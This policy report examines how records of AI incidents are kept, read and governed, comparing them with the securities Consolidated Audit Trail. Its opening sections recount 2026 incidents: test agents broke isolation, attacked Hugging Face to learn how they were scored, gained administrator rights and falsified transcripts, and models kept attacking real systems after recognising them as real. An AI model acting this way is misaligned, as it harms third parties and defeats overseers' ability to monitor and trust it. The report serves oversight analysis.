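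OpenAI's records of the attack on Hugging Face had more gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a set of hacking exercises, some of them impossible to solve. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on a copy of the agents' message board, containing more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and reasoning of one agent.

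Every message on the board should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it, so having both the messages and the transcripts let them check for missing material. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. Most transcripts were missing something, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had wiped recent activity, and some transcripts ended early.

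The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover them in the time available. The investigators estimated the times and tested their estimates against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. In the securities system, software can reject a report that lacks a time, and these transcripts would have failed that check.

The agents had built the message board inside a shared store of software packages, and it was never meant to be a log. OpenAI copied its contents on July 20, a week after the attack ended. By then some agents had gained administrator rights over the system and could have deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues thought deletion unlikely but could not rule it out. A law that required developers to keep only transcripts and usage records would not have covered this evidence. It would also need to require developers, as soon as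 they discovered an incident, to preserve every system the agents had used.

Hugging Face had its own records, which OpenAI did not control. Hugging Face says it cut the agents off on July 13, which matches OpenAI's transcripts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face published code and other evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report contained no code and left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

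### Transcripts that nobody read

Anthropic had the information it needed to find its incidents months before it found them. In each case, it had told the model that the test had no internet access. The connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company supplying the test environments, and the model broke into a real organisation's systems. In the worst incident, which involved four runs of one test, the model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

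The transcripts contained clear warnings. In all four of those runs, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but the model continued. In another incident, a different model wrote that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation and published one. A program that searched new transcripts for remarks like these might have alerted Anthropic the same day.

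Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and identified three incidents the next day. It notified the affected organisations on July 27. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. The records had therefore gone unread for about three months. The search that found the three incidents took about a day but missed a fourth, which came to light in August.

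Involving a second company, Irregular, had not helped. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Occasional sampling would probably have missed the problem too. The incidents involved only six runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them.

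OpenAI also learned of its incident late. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had reached OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19, and by July 20 the company had found evidence that its own agents were the intruders. According to Forlini, OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that OpenAI's teams had seen agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May.

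| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's test incidents |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Early signs in May; main attack July 11–13 | From April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| When the developer identified its own models | July 20 | July 24 |
| What came just before | Hugging Face's disclosure and an internal alert | OpenAI's disclosure |
| When the developer told the public | July 21 | July 30 |

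Each company examined its own records more closely after another company disclosed an incident. That is a good argument for compulsory incident reports, which would warn other developers even when the one reporting would rather stay silent. The chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the UK's AI minister, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

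Both developers have since expanded their monitoring. OpenAI says it now examines its agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely. But *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported in October that cases of agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August. In one case in the linked coverage, OpenAI's agents posted 53 user images online without the company's knowledge.

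### What it costs to read them

It would be expensive for an outside body to take over the reading. Most of the Hugging Face transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, an average of roughly $300 per transcript if the whole sum is counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Reading 20,000 runs as closely would cost about $6 million at the same rate, although a cheaper first pass could discard many of them.

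The investigators could not read so much, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it described an agent's attempt to insert malicious code at Hugging Face without making clear that the agent had disguised the change as routine. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

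OpenAI provided the model and the credits. A permanent outside reader would need its own computing budget and a choice of models from several developers. Without them, the company under investigation would still supply the model and computing used to read the evidence, even if someone else stored it.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI voluntarily admitted the investigators under an agreement reached on July 29. They originally planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data and noted that some was missing, for a total of six days.

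The extra visits made a large difference. At first, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they received an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage of the agents' project, and learned only then that it was an agent's name. The name usually referred to an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

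OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and virtually all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. This date range excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The agreement listed seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The investigators were not to assess whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry were adequate.

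The investigators could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They could not do the reruns in similar situations that METR had proposed in July, because they had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had encrypted that model and said its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators kept the right to state whether important material was missing, and they wrote that none was missing beyond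 the redactions marked in the report. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

METR took no payment other than the computing credits, but it depends on good relationships with developers, as Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote. They were also aware that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Even when a report discloses that a company removed a passage, readers can't tell which sentences the investigators softened themselves.

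The investigators praised OpenAI for answering questions openly, sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and allowing them to analyse the data quickly. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. Critics object that the team was too small and that the investigation left out some of the most alarming events, especially the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems. They also argue that no other industry would call a report independent if its subject could edit it and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

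The praise for OpenAI's conduct is fair, since the company repeatedly gave more access than it had first agreed to. But the critics are right about the arrangement, because it was OpenAI's choice to give the investigators a usable set of transcripts, and a less cooperative developer could have stopped after the first two days. Cotra told Axios that common rules were needed, "enforced uniformly and fairly".

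### Redactions and refused requests at Anthropic

METR had far more time at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for more than eleven weeks, ending on October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase.

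METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted from the public version a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its facts.

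This was a marked change from the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that none of them had removed anything important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted. The November assessment dealt with how Anthropic makes progress, which is presumably worth more to a competitor than evidence of agents misbehaving.

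In October, while the assessment was under way, Anthropic announced better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company had begun giving METR access like an employee's, to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. Сизов reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication and limited redactions to narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

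METR's November reports nevertheless describe a right to redact any non-public information. This may be because the work began in August, before the announcement. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

Even with heavy redaction, access to the records corrected a public statement by Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied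 a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

That difference mattered because Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. METR could make this correction without taking custody of anything, because it needed only to read the private version and be free to publish its disagreement.

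Elected officials have had less success. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White called the redacted information highly commercially sensitive but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

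Byrne's argument is stronger. The risk of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it does not explain why a public body that agreed to keep it secret could not read it. Anthropic had already shown the same material to a private organisation on those terms. If Anthropic refuses again, the public will have only METR's reputation as a reason to trust its reading of the evidence.

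### Employees who deal with evaluators

Outside investigators also depend on a developer's staff to explain the records and point out what is missing. Wijk and colleagues asked OpenAI researchers how the company had assembled the datasets, and found their openness helpful. According to Сизов, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

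An employer's encouragement does not legally protect staff, however. If staff can't tell which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired, they will probably say less, and the evaluator won't know what they left out. California's SB 53 protects employees who tell the Attorney General or federal authorities about catastrophic risks, but METR is neither. A law that gave evaluators access to records should therefore also protect employees who answer evaluators' questions, and specify which channels those employees may use.

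### Records that agents can change

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the changes they detected were small and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

If these transcripts had been moved to another organisation, it would have received the false entries along with the true ones, and a hash chain would have shown only that nobody had changed the text since it arrived. Whoever holds the log, the recorded system must therefore have no way to write to it. Separate software should record what an agent does, on machines the agent has no permission to use. An outside inspector should test whether that separation holds before relying on the log.

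### Which failures a new custodian would fix

For most of these failures, who held the records would have mattered less than who read them and who had a right to them.

| Failure in 2026 | Would outside custody have fixed it? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's transcripts went unread for months | Only if the custodian had searched them | Monitoring during the tests, with staff to follow up alerts |
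| OpenAI's transcripts had gaps and lacked times | No | A compulsory format and inspections of the recording software |
| OpenAI copied the message board after agents could have altered it | Partly, if the custodian already had an earlier copy | Frequent copies and a duty to preserve affected systems |
| OpenAI limited the dates and questions | Partly, for records the custodian already held | A legal right to demand records and set the scope |
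| Anthropic withheld evidence from a parliamentary committee | Only if the law let the custodian share it | A legal right for public authorities to read it in confidence |
| Agents falsified transcripts | No | A log that agents cannot write to |

Delays in delivering records would limit what a custodian could do, even if it read everything. Suppose OpenAI had sent its transcripts to an outside body on the CAT's schedule, by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The agents set up their main message board on the evening of Wednesday, July 8, and the main attack began early on Saturday, July 11. The records from Wednesday and Thursday would have arrived in time for an alert reader to warn OpenAI. Those from Friday and the weekend would not have been due until Monday, July 13, the day Hugging Face cut the agents off.

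To stop an agent mid-attack, someone must monitor it as it runs and have the authority to shut it down. The developer is best placed to do that. An outside body can check that the monitoring works, for example by staging a harmless breach and timing the response.

A legal right of access would do the most to fix failures of disclosure. The proposed investigation powers would let officials choose the dates, demand missing records and question staff without an invitation. They would also free evaluators such as METR from worrying that a critical report might end their access.

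Monitoring and a right of access are no substitute for a copy of the records that survives if the developer destroys its own. No developer is known to have destroyed its records in any of these incidents, but outsiders would have been unlikely to notice if one had.

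## Who controls a shared log: votes and conflicts of interest

If a consortium kept the surviving copy of a developer's records, its members would decide together what to log, how much to spend and perhaps who could search the log. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has worked this way for years, and the organisations that own it, pay for it and use it disagree about whether its voting rules are fair.

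### How the CAT's owners vote

The self-regulatory organisations (SROs) own the CAT in equal shares, regardless of their size, through a company governed by the CAT NMS Plan (2020). An SRO can transfer its stake only to an exchange or association that takes over its business, and it needs the SEC's approval to leave. A newly licensed exchange joins by signing the plan and paying an entry fee, which the existing members set by majority vote.

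The company's Operating Committee usually meets every two weeks. Each SRO appoints one member to cast its vote and can replace that member at any time. One person can represent several exchanges that share a parent company and cast a vote for each.

The committee can choose the chair, interpret the agreement, set funding policies or close a meeting to outsiders by majority vote. It needs two-thirds to choose a new contractor, sign a major contract, make a major change to the system, or amend the technical specifications that tell firms what to report. Both thresholds are based on everyone entitled to vote, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. According to CAT NMS Plan's *How is the Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC managed?*, a few actions need a unanimous vote, including making the SROs put more capital into the company.

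The agreement makes each committee member the agent of the SRO that appointed them. It also frees members from any fiduciary duty to the company, which would normally require a director to put the company's interests first. The CAT's chief compliance officer and chief information security officer do owe the company that duty, even though the contractor employs them.

Other market participants sit on an Advisory Committee, which has no vote. The agreement reserves seven of its 14 seats for broker-dealers and clearing firms of different kinds, and three for institutional investors. The rest go to an individual investor, a financial economist, a regulatory expert and a company that files CAT reports for others. The Operating Committee chooses all 14 members. They may attend its meetings and give their views before it decides, but the Operating Committee can continue in closed session by majority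 vote. SEC representatives can stay, but Advisory Committee members need an invitation.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, complained to the SEC that the Operating Committee had completely ignored the advisers' recommendations. Markets Media's *Industry Starts Next Round of CAT Dialog* (2018) reported that the committee had not officially engaged with brokers and investors for 14 months. The committee then set up a working group on the technical specifications, co-chaired by a FINRA vice president and a compliance manager from the trading firm Susquehanna. The group gave broker-dealers a way to influence the details of reporting, but no vote on the design or the budget.

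### Four exchange groups with 21 votes

Each SRO has one vote, so a company that owns several exchanges has several votes. The SEC's April 2026 concept release cites a complaint from FINRA that four exchange groups held 21 of the 27 votes. Cboe and Nasdaq had six each, NYSE had five and MIAX had four. FINRA and five independent exchanges had the other six.

A majority of the 27 votes was 14, and two-thirds was 18. Any three of the four groups could therefore pass a majority decision, and all four together could pass anything that didn't require unanimity. Blocking a two-thirds decision took ten votes, which Cboe and Nasdaq had between them but FINRA and all the independent exchanges together did not.

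The SEC asked in the release whether each group should have a single vote instead. A separate plan governing the publication of stock prices already does this, but gives a second vote to any group or independent exchange with more than 15% of trading. The table compares the present rule with both alternatives. Its last row assumes that three of the four groups qualify for a second vote.

| Voting rule | All votes | Majority | Two-thirds | The four groups' votes | What the four could do together |
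|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per SRO | 27 | 14 | 18 | 21 | Pass majority and two-thirds decisions |
| One vote per group or independent SRO | 10 | 6 | 7 | 4 | Block two-thirds decisions, but pass nothing alone |
| The same, with a second vote for three groups | 13 | 7 | 9 | 7 | Pass majority decisions and block two-thirds decisions |

One vote per group would give FINRA and the independent exchanges a bare majority. The second votes, based on market share, would return that majority to the four groups, so this small adjustment could undo most of the reform.

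The number of SROs has grown since FINRA's count. Texas Stock Exchange joined in May 2026, according to the CAT NMS Plan's list of amendments, and Legis1 put the total at 29 in November. Even if neither newcomer belongs to one of the four groups, those groups would hold 21 of 29 votes, and a two-thirds majority would require 20. A group also gains a vote whenever it opens another exchange that joins the plan, as MIAX did with its Sapphire exchange in July 2024.

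FINRA's figure shows what the four groups could do if they agreed, but they don't always. In 2025, the company proposed a new funding model for the CAT. SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) records that FINRA and Cboe's exchanges suggested a temporary solution instead. The company later reworded its proposal to avoid implying that every SRO had voted for it. FINRA and Cboe had seven votes between them, too few to block even a two-thirds decision, but the SEC limited the new model to two years. An outvoted member of the CAT can still take its case to the regulator, an appeal that a purely private consortium would not offer.

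### Nasdaq v. SEC and outside votes

The SEC can't simply give broker-dealers or investors a vote. A federal appeals court ruled against that in July 2022, in a case about the plans for publishing stock prices.

The SEC had ordered the SROs to replace three of those plans with one. It wanted outsiders representing investors, broker-dealers, data vendors and listed companies to hold one-third of the votes on the new plan's operating committee. It also wanted to allocate the SROs' votes by corporate group and require an administrator independent of any company that sold its own market data. Exchanges owned by Nasdaq, NYSE and Cboe sued over all three requirements.

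In *The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC, et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2022), the court rejected the outside votes in an opinion by Judge Henderson. The Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC require self-regulatory organizations (SROs) "to act jointly" in running the national market system. The court reasoned that Congress, by naming SROs, had excluded everyone else. Unlike investors and data vendors, SROs share legal duties to enforce the securities laws. The same section of the Act provides for outsiders to serve as advisers, which suggested that Congress had considered their role and decided against giving them more power.

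The SEC argued that the Act did not address outsiders, and that it named SROs only to ease antitrust concerns about competitors acting together. The court replied that this explanation, even if true, did not show that anyone else could vote. The court assumed, in the SEC's favour, that the Act was ambiguous, but still reached this conclusion.

The exchanges lost on the other two points. The court held that acting jointly means acting together, which does not require equal votes. The SEC had supported group voting by noting that it knew of no exchange in these plans that had ever voted differently from its affiliates. On the administrator, the court accepted a plausible conflict of interest as reason enough, without proof that anyone had misused confidential information.

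The SEC could therefore probably reallocate the CAT's votes among the SROs, but only Congress could give a vote to broker-dealers, investors or members of the public.

### Conflicts of interest in the CAT

Most exchanges are now profit-seeking companies as well as regulators. They also compete with some of the broker-dealers they bill for the CAT, because broker-dealers can run private trading venues. The exchanges avoid any cost that the Operating Committee shifts to broker-dealers. The SEC found a comparable conflict in the market-data plans, where exchanges controlled the public price feeds while selling their own data products. It concluded that this had weakened their incentive to improve the public feeds.

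The exchanges do have some reason to keep the CAT useful and affordable, because they need it for their own investigations and pay part of its cost. The SEC also reviews their fees. As the SEC pointed out in its concept release, giving broker-dealers more power would create a different conflict, because the SROs regulate them. A firm that expected an investigation might prefer a less detailed audit trail. These are good reasons not to hand control to broker-dealers, but they don't remove the exchanges' incentive to make their competitors pay.

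FINRA votes on the Operating Committee while its subsidiary, FINRA CAT, runs the database under contract. A notice on Justia (2014) shows FINRA acknowledged this kind of double role when it was helping to write the CAT plan and intended to bid for the work. The plan now bars FINRA's representative from chairing the committee and from voting on FINRA CAT's contracts or removal. FINRA also has only one vote, and its complaints about the exchange groups suggest this gives it little control.

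However, the automatic ban does not expressly cover votes on changes to the system or its specifications that create more work for the contractor. On such a vote, FINRA's representative could step aside voluntarily, or two-thirds of the other members could require it. FINRA's larger advantage is probably information, since the rest of the committee depends on FINRA's subsidiary to explain how the system works and what a change would involve.

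SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* argues that broker-dealers fund most of the system but have no direct say in how the committee spends the money. SIFMA is their trade association, so it has an interest in lower fees. Its members can still advise the committee, comment on its proposals to the SEC and go to court, where another trade group overturned an earlier funding order in 2025. But these options mostly come after the committee has chosen a design, when changing it costs more.

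SIFMA also argues that the SEC, which uses the CAT's data but doesn't pay for it, "has no incentive to control what it costs". That is too strong, since the SEC approved cost-saving packages in December 2024 and March 2026, the second with a spending cap. The SROs also benefit from the data. But an agency that pays from its own budget must choose between more data and other work, and the SEC currently doesn't have to. Its November proposal to take over the CAT would change this by funding the system through Congress.

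### When the voters are the subjects of the log

Excluding broker-dealers from the vote prevents them from voting to make their own conduct harder to see, though it seems unfair when they are billed for the log.

A consortium of frontier developers would have no such protection, because the voters would be the companies under scrutiny and would share an interest in leaving out expensive or embarrassing information. Recusal, in which a member with a conflict of interest gives up its vote, works when only one member has the conflict. If the question is whether every developer must submit its models' reasoning, they all have the same conflict, and recusing them would leave nobody to vote.

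### Five developers and three possible boards

Suppose five developers, A to E, jointly own a log of internal test transcripts. A water company reports that an agent from one of Developer A's tests broke into the company's systems, and the log's staff want to open an inquiry. When the members meet to discuss it, Developer A also proposes removing the models' reasoning from the log format and cutting the budget for reviewers. Another member proposes a new field to record when an agent starts copies of itself.

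The consortium borrows the CAT's method of counting votes. It requires a majority for inquiries and budgets, and two-thirds for changes to the format. The table compares a board of developers alone with two boards that include outside voting members, such as security researchers or representatives of the public. It assumes the outsiders vote for more oversight unless stated otherwise.

| Board | Who could block the inquiry | Who could remove the reasoning | Who could block the new field | Who could cut the budget |
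|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers | A and two other developers | Any four developers | Any two developers | Any three developers |
| Five developers and two outsiders | A and three other developers | All five developers | Any three developers | Any four developers |
| Five developers and six outsiders | All five developers and one outsider | All five developers and three outsiders | Any four developers | All five developers and one outsider |

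On the first board, Developer A needs only two allies to block the inquiry. Recusing A would not help, because a majority of the remaining four members is still three, so two opponents could still block it. Recusal would help if the inquiry needed a two-thirds vote, because A would then need two allies to block it, rather than the one it would need when voting.

Two outsiders on the board make obstruction harder, but the developers can still control every decision if they agree with each other. On the third board, the outsiders can open an inquiry or protect the budget without any developer's support, but they can't add the new field alone because that takes eight of the 11 votes.

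A two-thirds rule for changing the format protects existing fields, but it also makes new ones hard to add. AI changes quickly, so if two developers on the first board keep rejecting new fields, the log will miss more of what their models do with each release, even if no one votes to remove a field. The consortium could reduce this problem by requiring two-thirds to remove a field but only a majority to add one. Three developers could still block an addition on the first board, but the six outsiders on the third board could approve it themselves.

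The developers could stop the inquiry more quietly by cutting the budget than by voting against it. The inquiry would stay open and the records would remain in the log, but nobody would have the time or computing power to read them. The developers could also present the cut as an ordinary saving, which would be easier to defend in public than a refusal to investigate.

Developers might not protect one another, since they compete. Developers B, C and D could vote for an inquiry because A had done something dangerous, or because they hoped to learn about its unreleased model. The consortium could weaken the second motive by letting its investigators report to a regulator and keeping A's records from the other members. But a developer that expects to have an incident of its own someday has a reason to oppose an inquiry into A.

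### Making outside votes count

The numbers in the table depend on who appoints the outsiders. If the developers choose them, as the CAT's Operating Committee chooses its advisers, they can pick people who seldom disagree. A regulator could instead appoint them for fixed terms that the developers cannot cut short. The law could also require every board member to serve the log's public purpose, a duty that the CAT's agreement doesn't impose on its committee.

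A special veto for the developers would defeat the purpose of an outside majority. The SEC's design for the stock-price plan gave the SROs such a veto over some decisions by requiring both two-thirds of all votes and a majority of the SROs' votes. If the consortium used that rule for inquiries, any three developers could block an inquiry even if all six outsiders and the other two developers wanted it.

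Corporate structure can also distort the count. If Developer A joined through three subsidiaries with a vote each, the first board would have seven votes and A would need just one ally to block an inquiry. Giving each corporate group one vote would solve that problem but might miss looser connections, such as those that Amazon and Google have with Anthropic. An AI consortium would need to define a group to include companies linked by large investments or commercial partnerships.

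*Nasdaq v. SEC* interpreted the securities laws, so it would not prevent Congress from giving outsiders a vote in an AI consortium. But Congress would need to grant that vote explicitly, because a law that only authorised "frontier developers to act jointly" would be open to the same argument that defeated the SEC.

The SEC and each SRO have a right to use CAT data for their regulatory work, and they can begin an investigation without a vote of the Operating Committee. An AI law could give a regulator the same right. It could also set a minimum format that members may extend but not reduce, and require the regulator's consent to any budget cut. The board would still choose contractors and work out technical details, where the developers' expertise is most useful. A voluntary consortium could write similar protections into its own agreement, but its members could later vote to remove them.

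## Who pays for a shared log

Even a log with fair voting rules needs someone to pay for it every year, and the bill is hard to predict. When the SEC approved the plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in 2016, it expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was more than four times as much. The table's figures come from the SEC's concept release, except the last, which comes from CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026). CAT LLC is the company through which the self-regulatory organisations (SROs) own the system.

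| Estimate or budget | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| SEC's estimate, 2016 | $55.8 million |
| First budget for 2025 | $248 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in May 2025 | $228 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in November 2025 | $188 million |
| First budget for 2026 | $156 million |
| 2026 budget, revised in March 2026 | $147 million |

### What the system cost to build and run

The SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail to cost between $37.5 million and $65 million to build. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, a law firm's note on a 2025 court ruling, puts the figure at $518 million, about eight times the top of that range. But the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), which approved the current fees, puts construction costs at only $46 million by the end of 2022 and $58.6 million by September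 2025, both in 2016 dollars. Sidley's figure probably includes operating costs. The order's yearly totals for building and running the system add up to about $463 million by the end of 2022, and would be higher without the adjustment for inflation.

The SEC's count understates the cost of construction, though, because it leaves out a failed first attempt. In 2019 the SROs wrote off the work of their original contractor, Thesys, and FINRA CAT took over. Adding the $72.8 million cost of that work brings the construction cost to about $119 million by the end of 2022, nearly twice the highest estimate. The SROs must bear $79.3 million of the system's early costs themselves, slightly more than they lost on Thesys.

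Running the system caused the larger overrun. In 2016 dollars, operating costs peaked at $168 million in 2024, three times the SEC's estimate. The SEC had seen less optimistic estimates. Those for the first five years, including construction, ranged from $159.8 million to $538.7 million, and the actual total was $566 million, 5% above the highest. The 2016 estimates omitted insurance, legal fees and some kinds of data, but legal, insurance and other general expenses explain little of the gap because they make up only 5% to 7% of operating costs, while cloud hosting makes up two-thirds to three-quarters.

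### The price of a million records

In their plan, the SROs assumed that the CAT would take in at least 58 billion records on each of 252 trading days, or about 14.6 trillion a year. At $55.8 million, that is $3.82 per million records. In 2024, the CAT took in 154 trillion events. Dividing the first 2025 budget by that number gives $1.61 per million, so the unit cost appears to have fallen by more than half while the total cost rose.

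That comparison mixes two years and ignores inflation. Using the 2024 operating cost in 2016 dollars gives a lower price, about $1.09 per million events. This is still rough, because the plan counted records and the SROs now count events, which may differ. A lower unit price also doesn't prove good management, since computing and storage generally became cheaper over those years.

At the price implied by the plan, 154 trillion events would have cost about $588 million. Higher volume therefore explains much of why the total exceeded the estimate, as the SROs and the SEC have argued.

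Citadel Securities, the trading firm, replies that costs later fell while trading reached record levels. The SEC's figures support this claim. Operating costs fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025, even though average daily messages in the first half of 2025 were 65% above the 2024 level for shares and 44% above it for options. The budget for cloud hosting fell from $159 million in the May 2025 budget to $78 million in the revised 2026 budget, according to an SEC (2026) notice of new CAT fees. A cut that large means the system had been doing a lot of expensive work that its users could manage without. The SROs could not stop that work on their own, because many of the requirements came from the SEC, which had to agree to relax them.

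### What regulators gave up to save money

The best target for savings was the quotes of options market makers, who continually post prices at which they will buy or sell and change them as the market moves. In the first quarter of 2024, these quotes accounted for 63% of all events in the CAT, though most never led to a trade. The SEC's concept release describes the measures of 2024 and 2025 and the end of customer data in the CAT. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) summarises the March 2026 package.

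| Approved | What changed | What regulators gave up |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Lighter rules for processing, searching and storing options market makers' quotes; cheaper storage for raw data and working copies older than 15 days | Some ability to search and analyse the most common type of event; fast access to older raw data |
| September 2025 | Looser rules on linking orders, reprocessing late records, storing data and running an online search tool | Faster linking, fuller correction of late records and some search functions |
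| January 2026 | No customer or account information | The ability to identify a customer without asking a broker-dealer |
| March 2026 | Permission to delete data older than three years; slower processing; fewer reporting requirements; a spending cap | Older evidence, speed and some kinds of record |

The SROs expected the first package to save $16 million a year in 2016 dollars. Costs fell by $26 million in 2025, although the September measures may have contributed. RegAlert reports that the SEC expects the March 2026 package to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, plus $19.4 million to $24.1 million in incremental savings.

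Some of these savings move costs elsewhere. Ending the collection of customer information should save the CAT at least $7 million a year, but the SEC expects to send more blue-sheet requests as a result. It made 5,109 requests in 2024, which led to 201,605 letters to firms. The CAT's budget does not include the firms' work in answering these letters.

Deleting old data is riskier than delaying linked records. An investigator who discovers a fraud after four years can't recover deleted orders from the CAT, while one who waits an extra day for linked records loses only time. An operator looking for savings should therefore cut duplicated and rarely used data first, and shorten retention last.

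### Six years of arguments over the bill

The 2016 plan allowed the SROs to share the cost with broker-dealers. Exchanges and private trading venues would pay according to their market share, and broker-dealers according to the number of messages they sent. But the SROs proposed, withdrew and refiled several versions of the fees, and for years they paid for the system alone by lending money to CAT LLC. To push them to finish building it, the SEC decided in 2020 that they could recover less from broker-dealers if they missed deadlines.

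In September 2023, the SEC approved a formula that would split the cost of each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and either the exchange or FINRA. Broker-dealers would also repay two-thirds of the eligible past costs that the SROs had covered with loans.

The American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged this formula in court. In July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit overturned the SEC's approval because the SEC had not justified letting the SROs pass their third on to broker-dealers through later fees, and because it had relied on its 2016 economic analysis instead of the system's actual costs. The court did not object to the split itself. As Sidley explains, the SROs' share was supposed to give them a financial reason to keep costs down, which they would lose if someone else paid it.

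CAT LLC stopped billing broker-dealers that November and paid its expenses from its reserve. Its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025), approved in December, assumed no fee income and projected that the reserve would run out by the end of September 2026. The company warned the SEC that the SROs might refuse to lend it more money.

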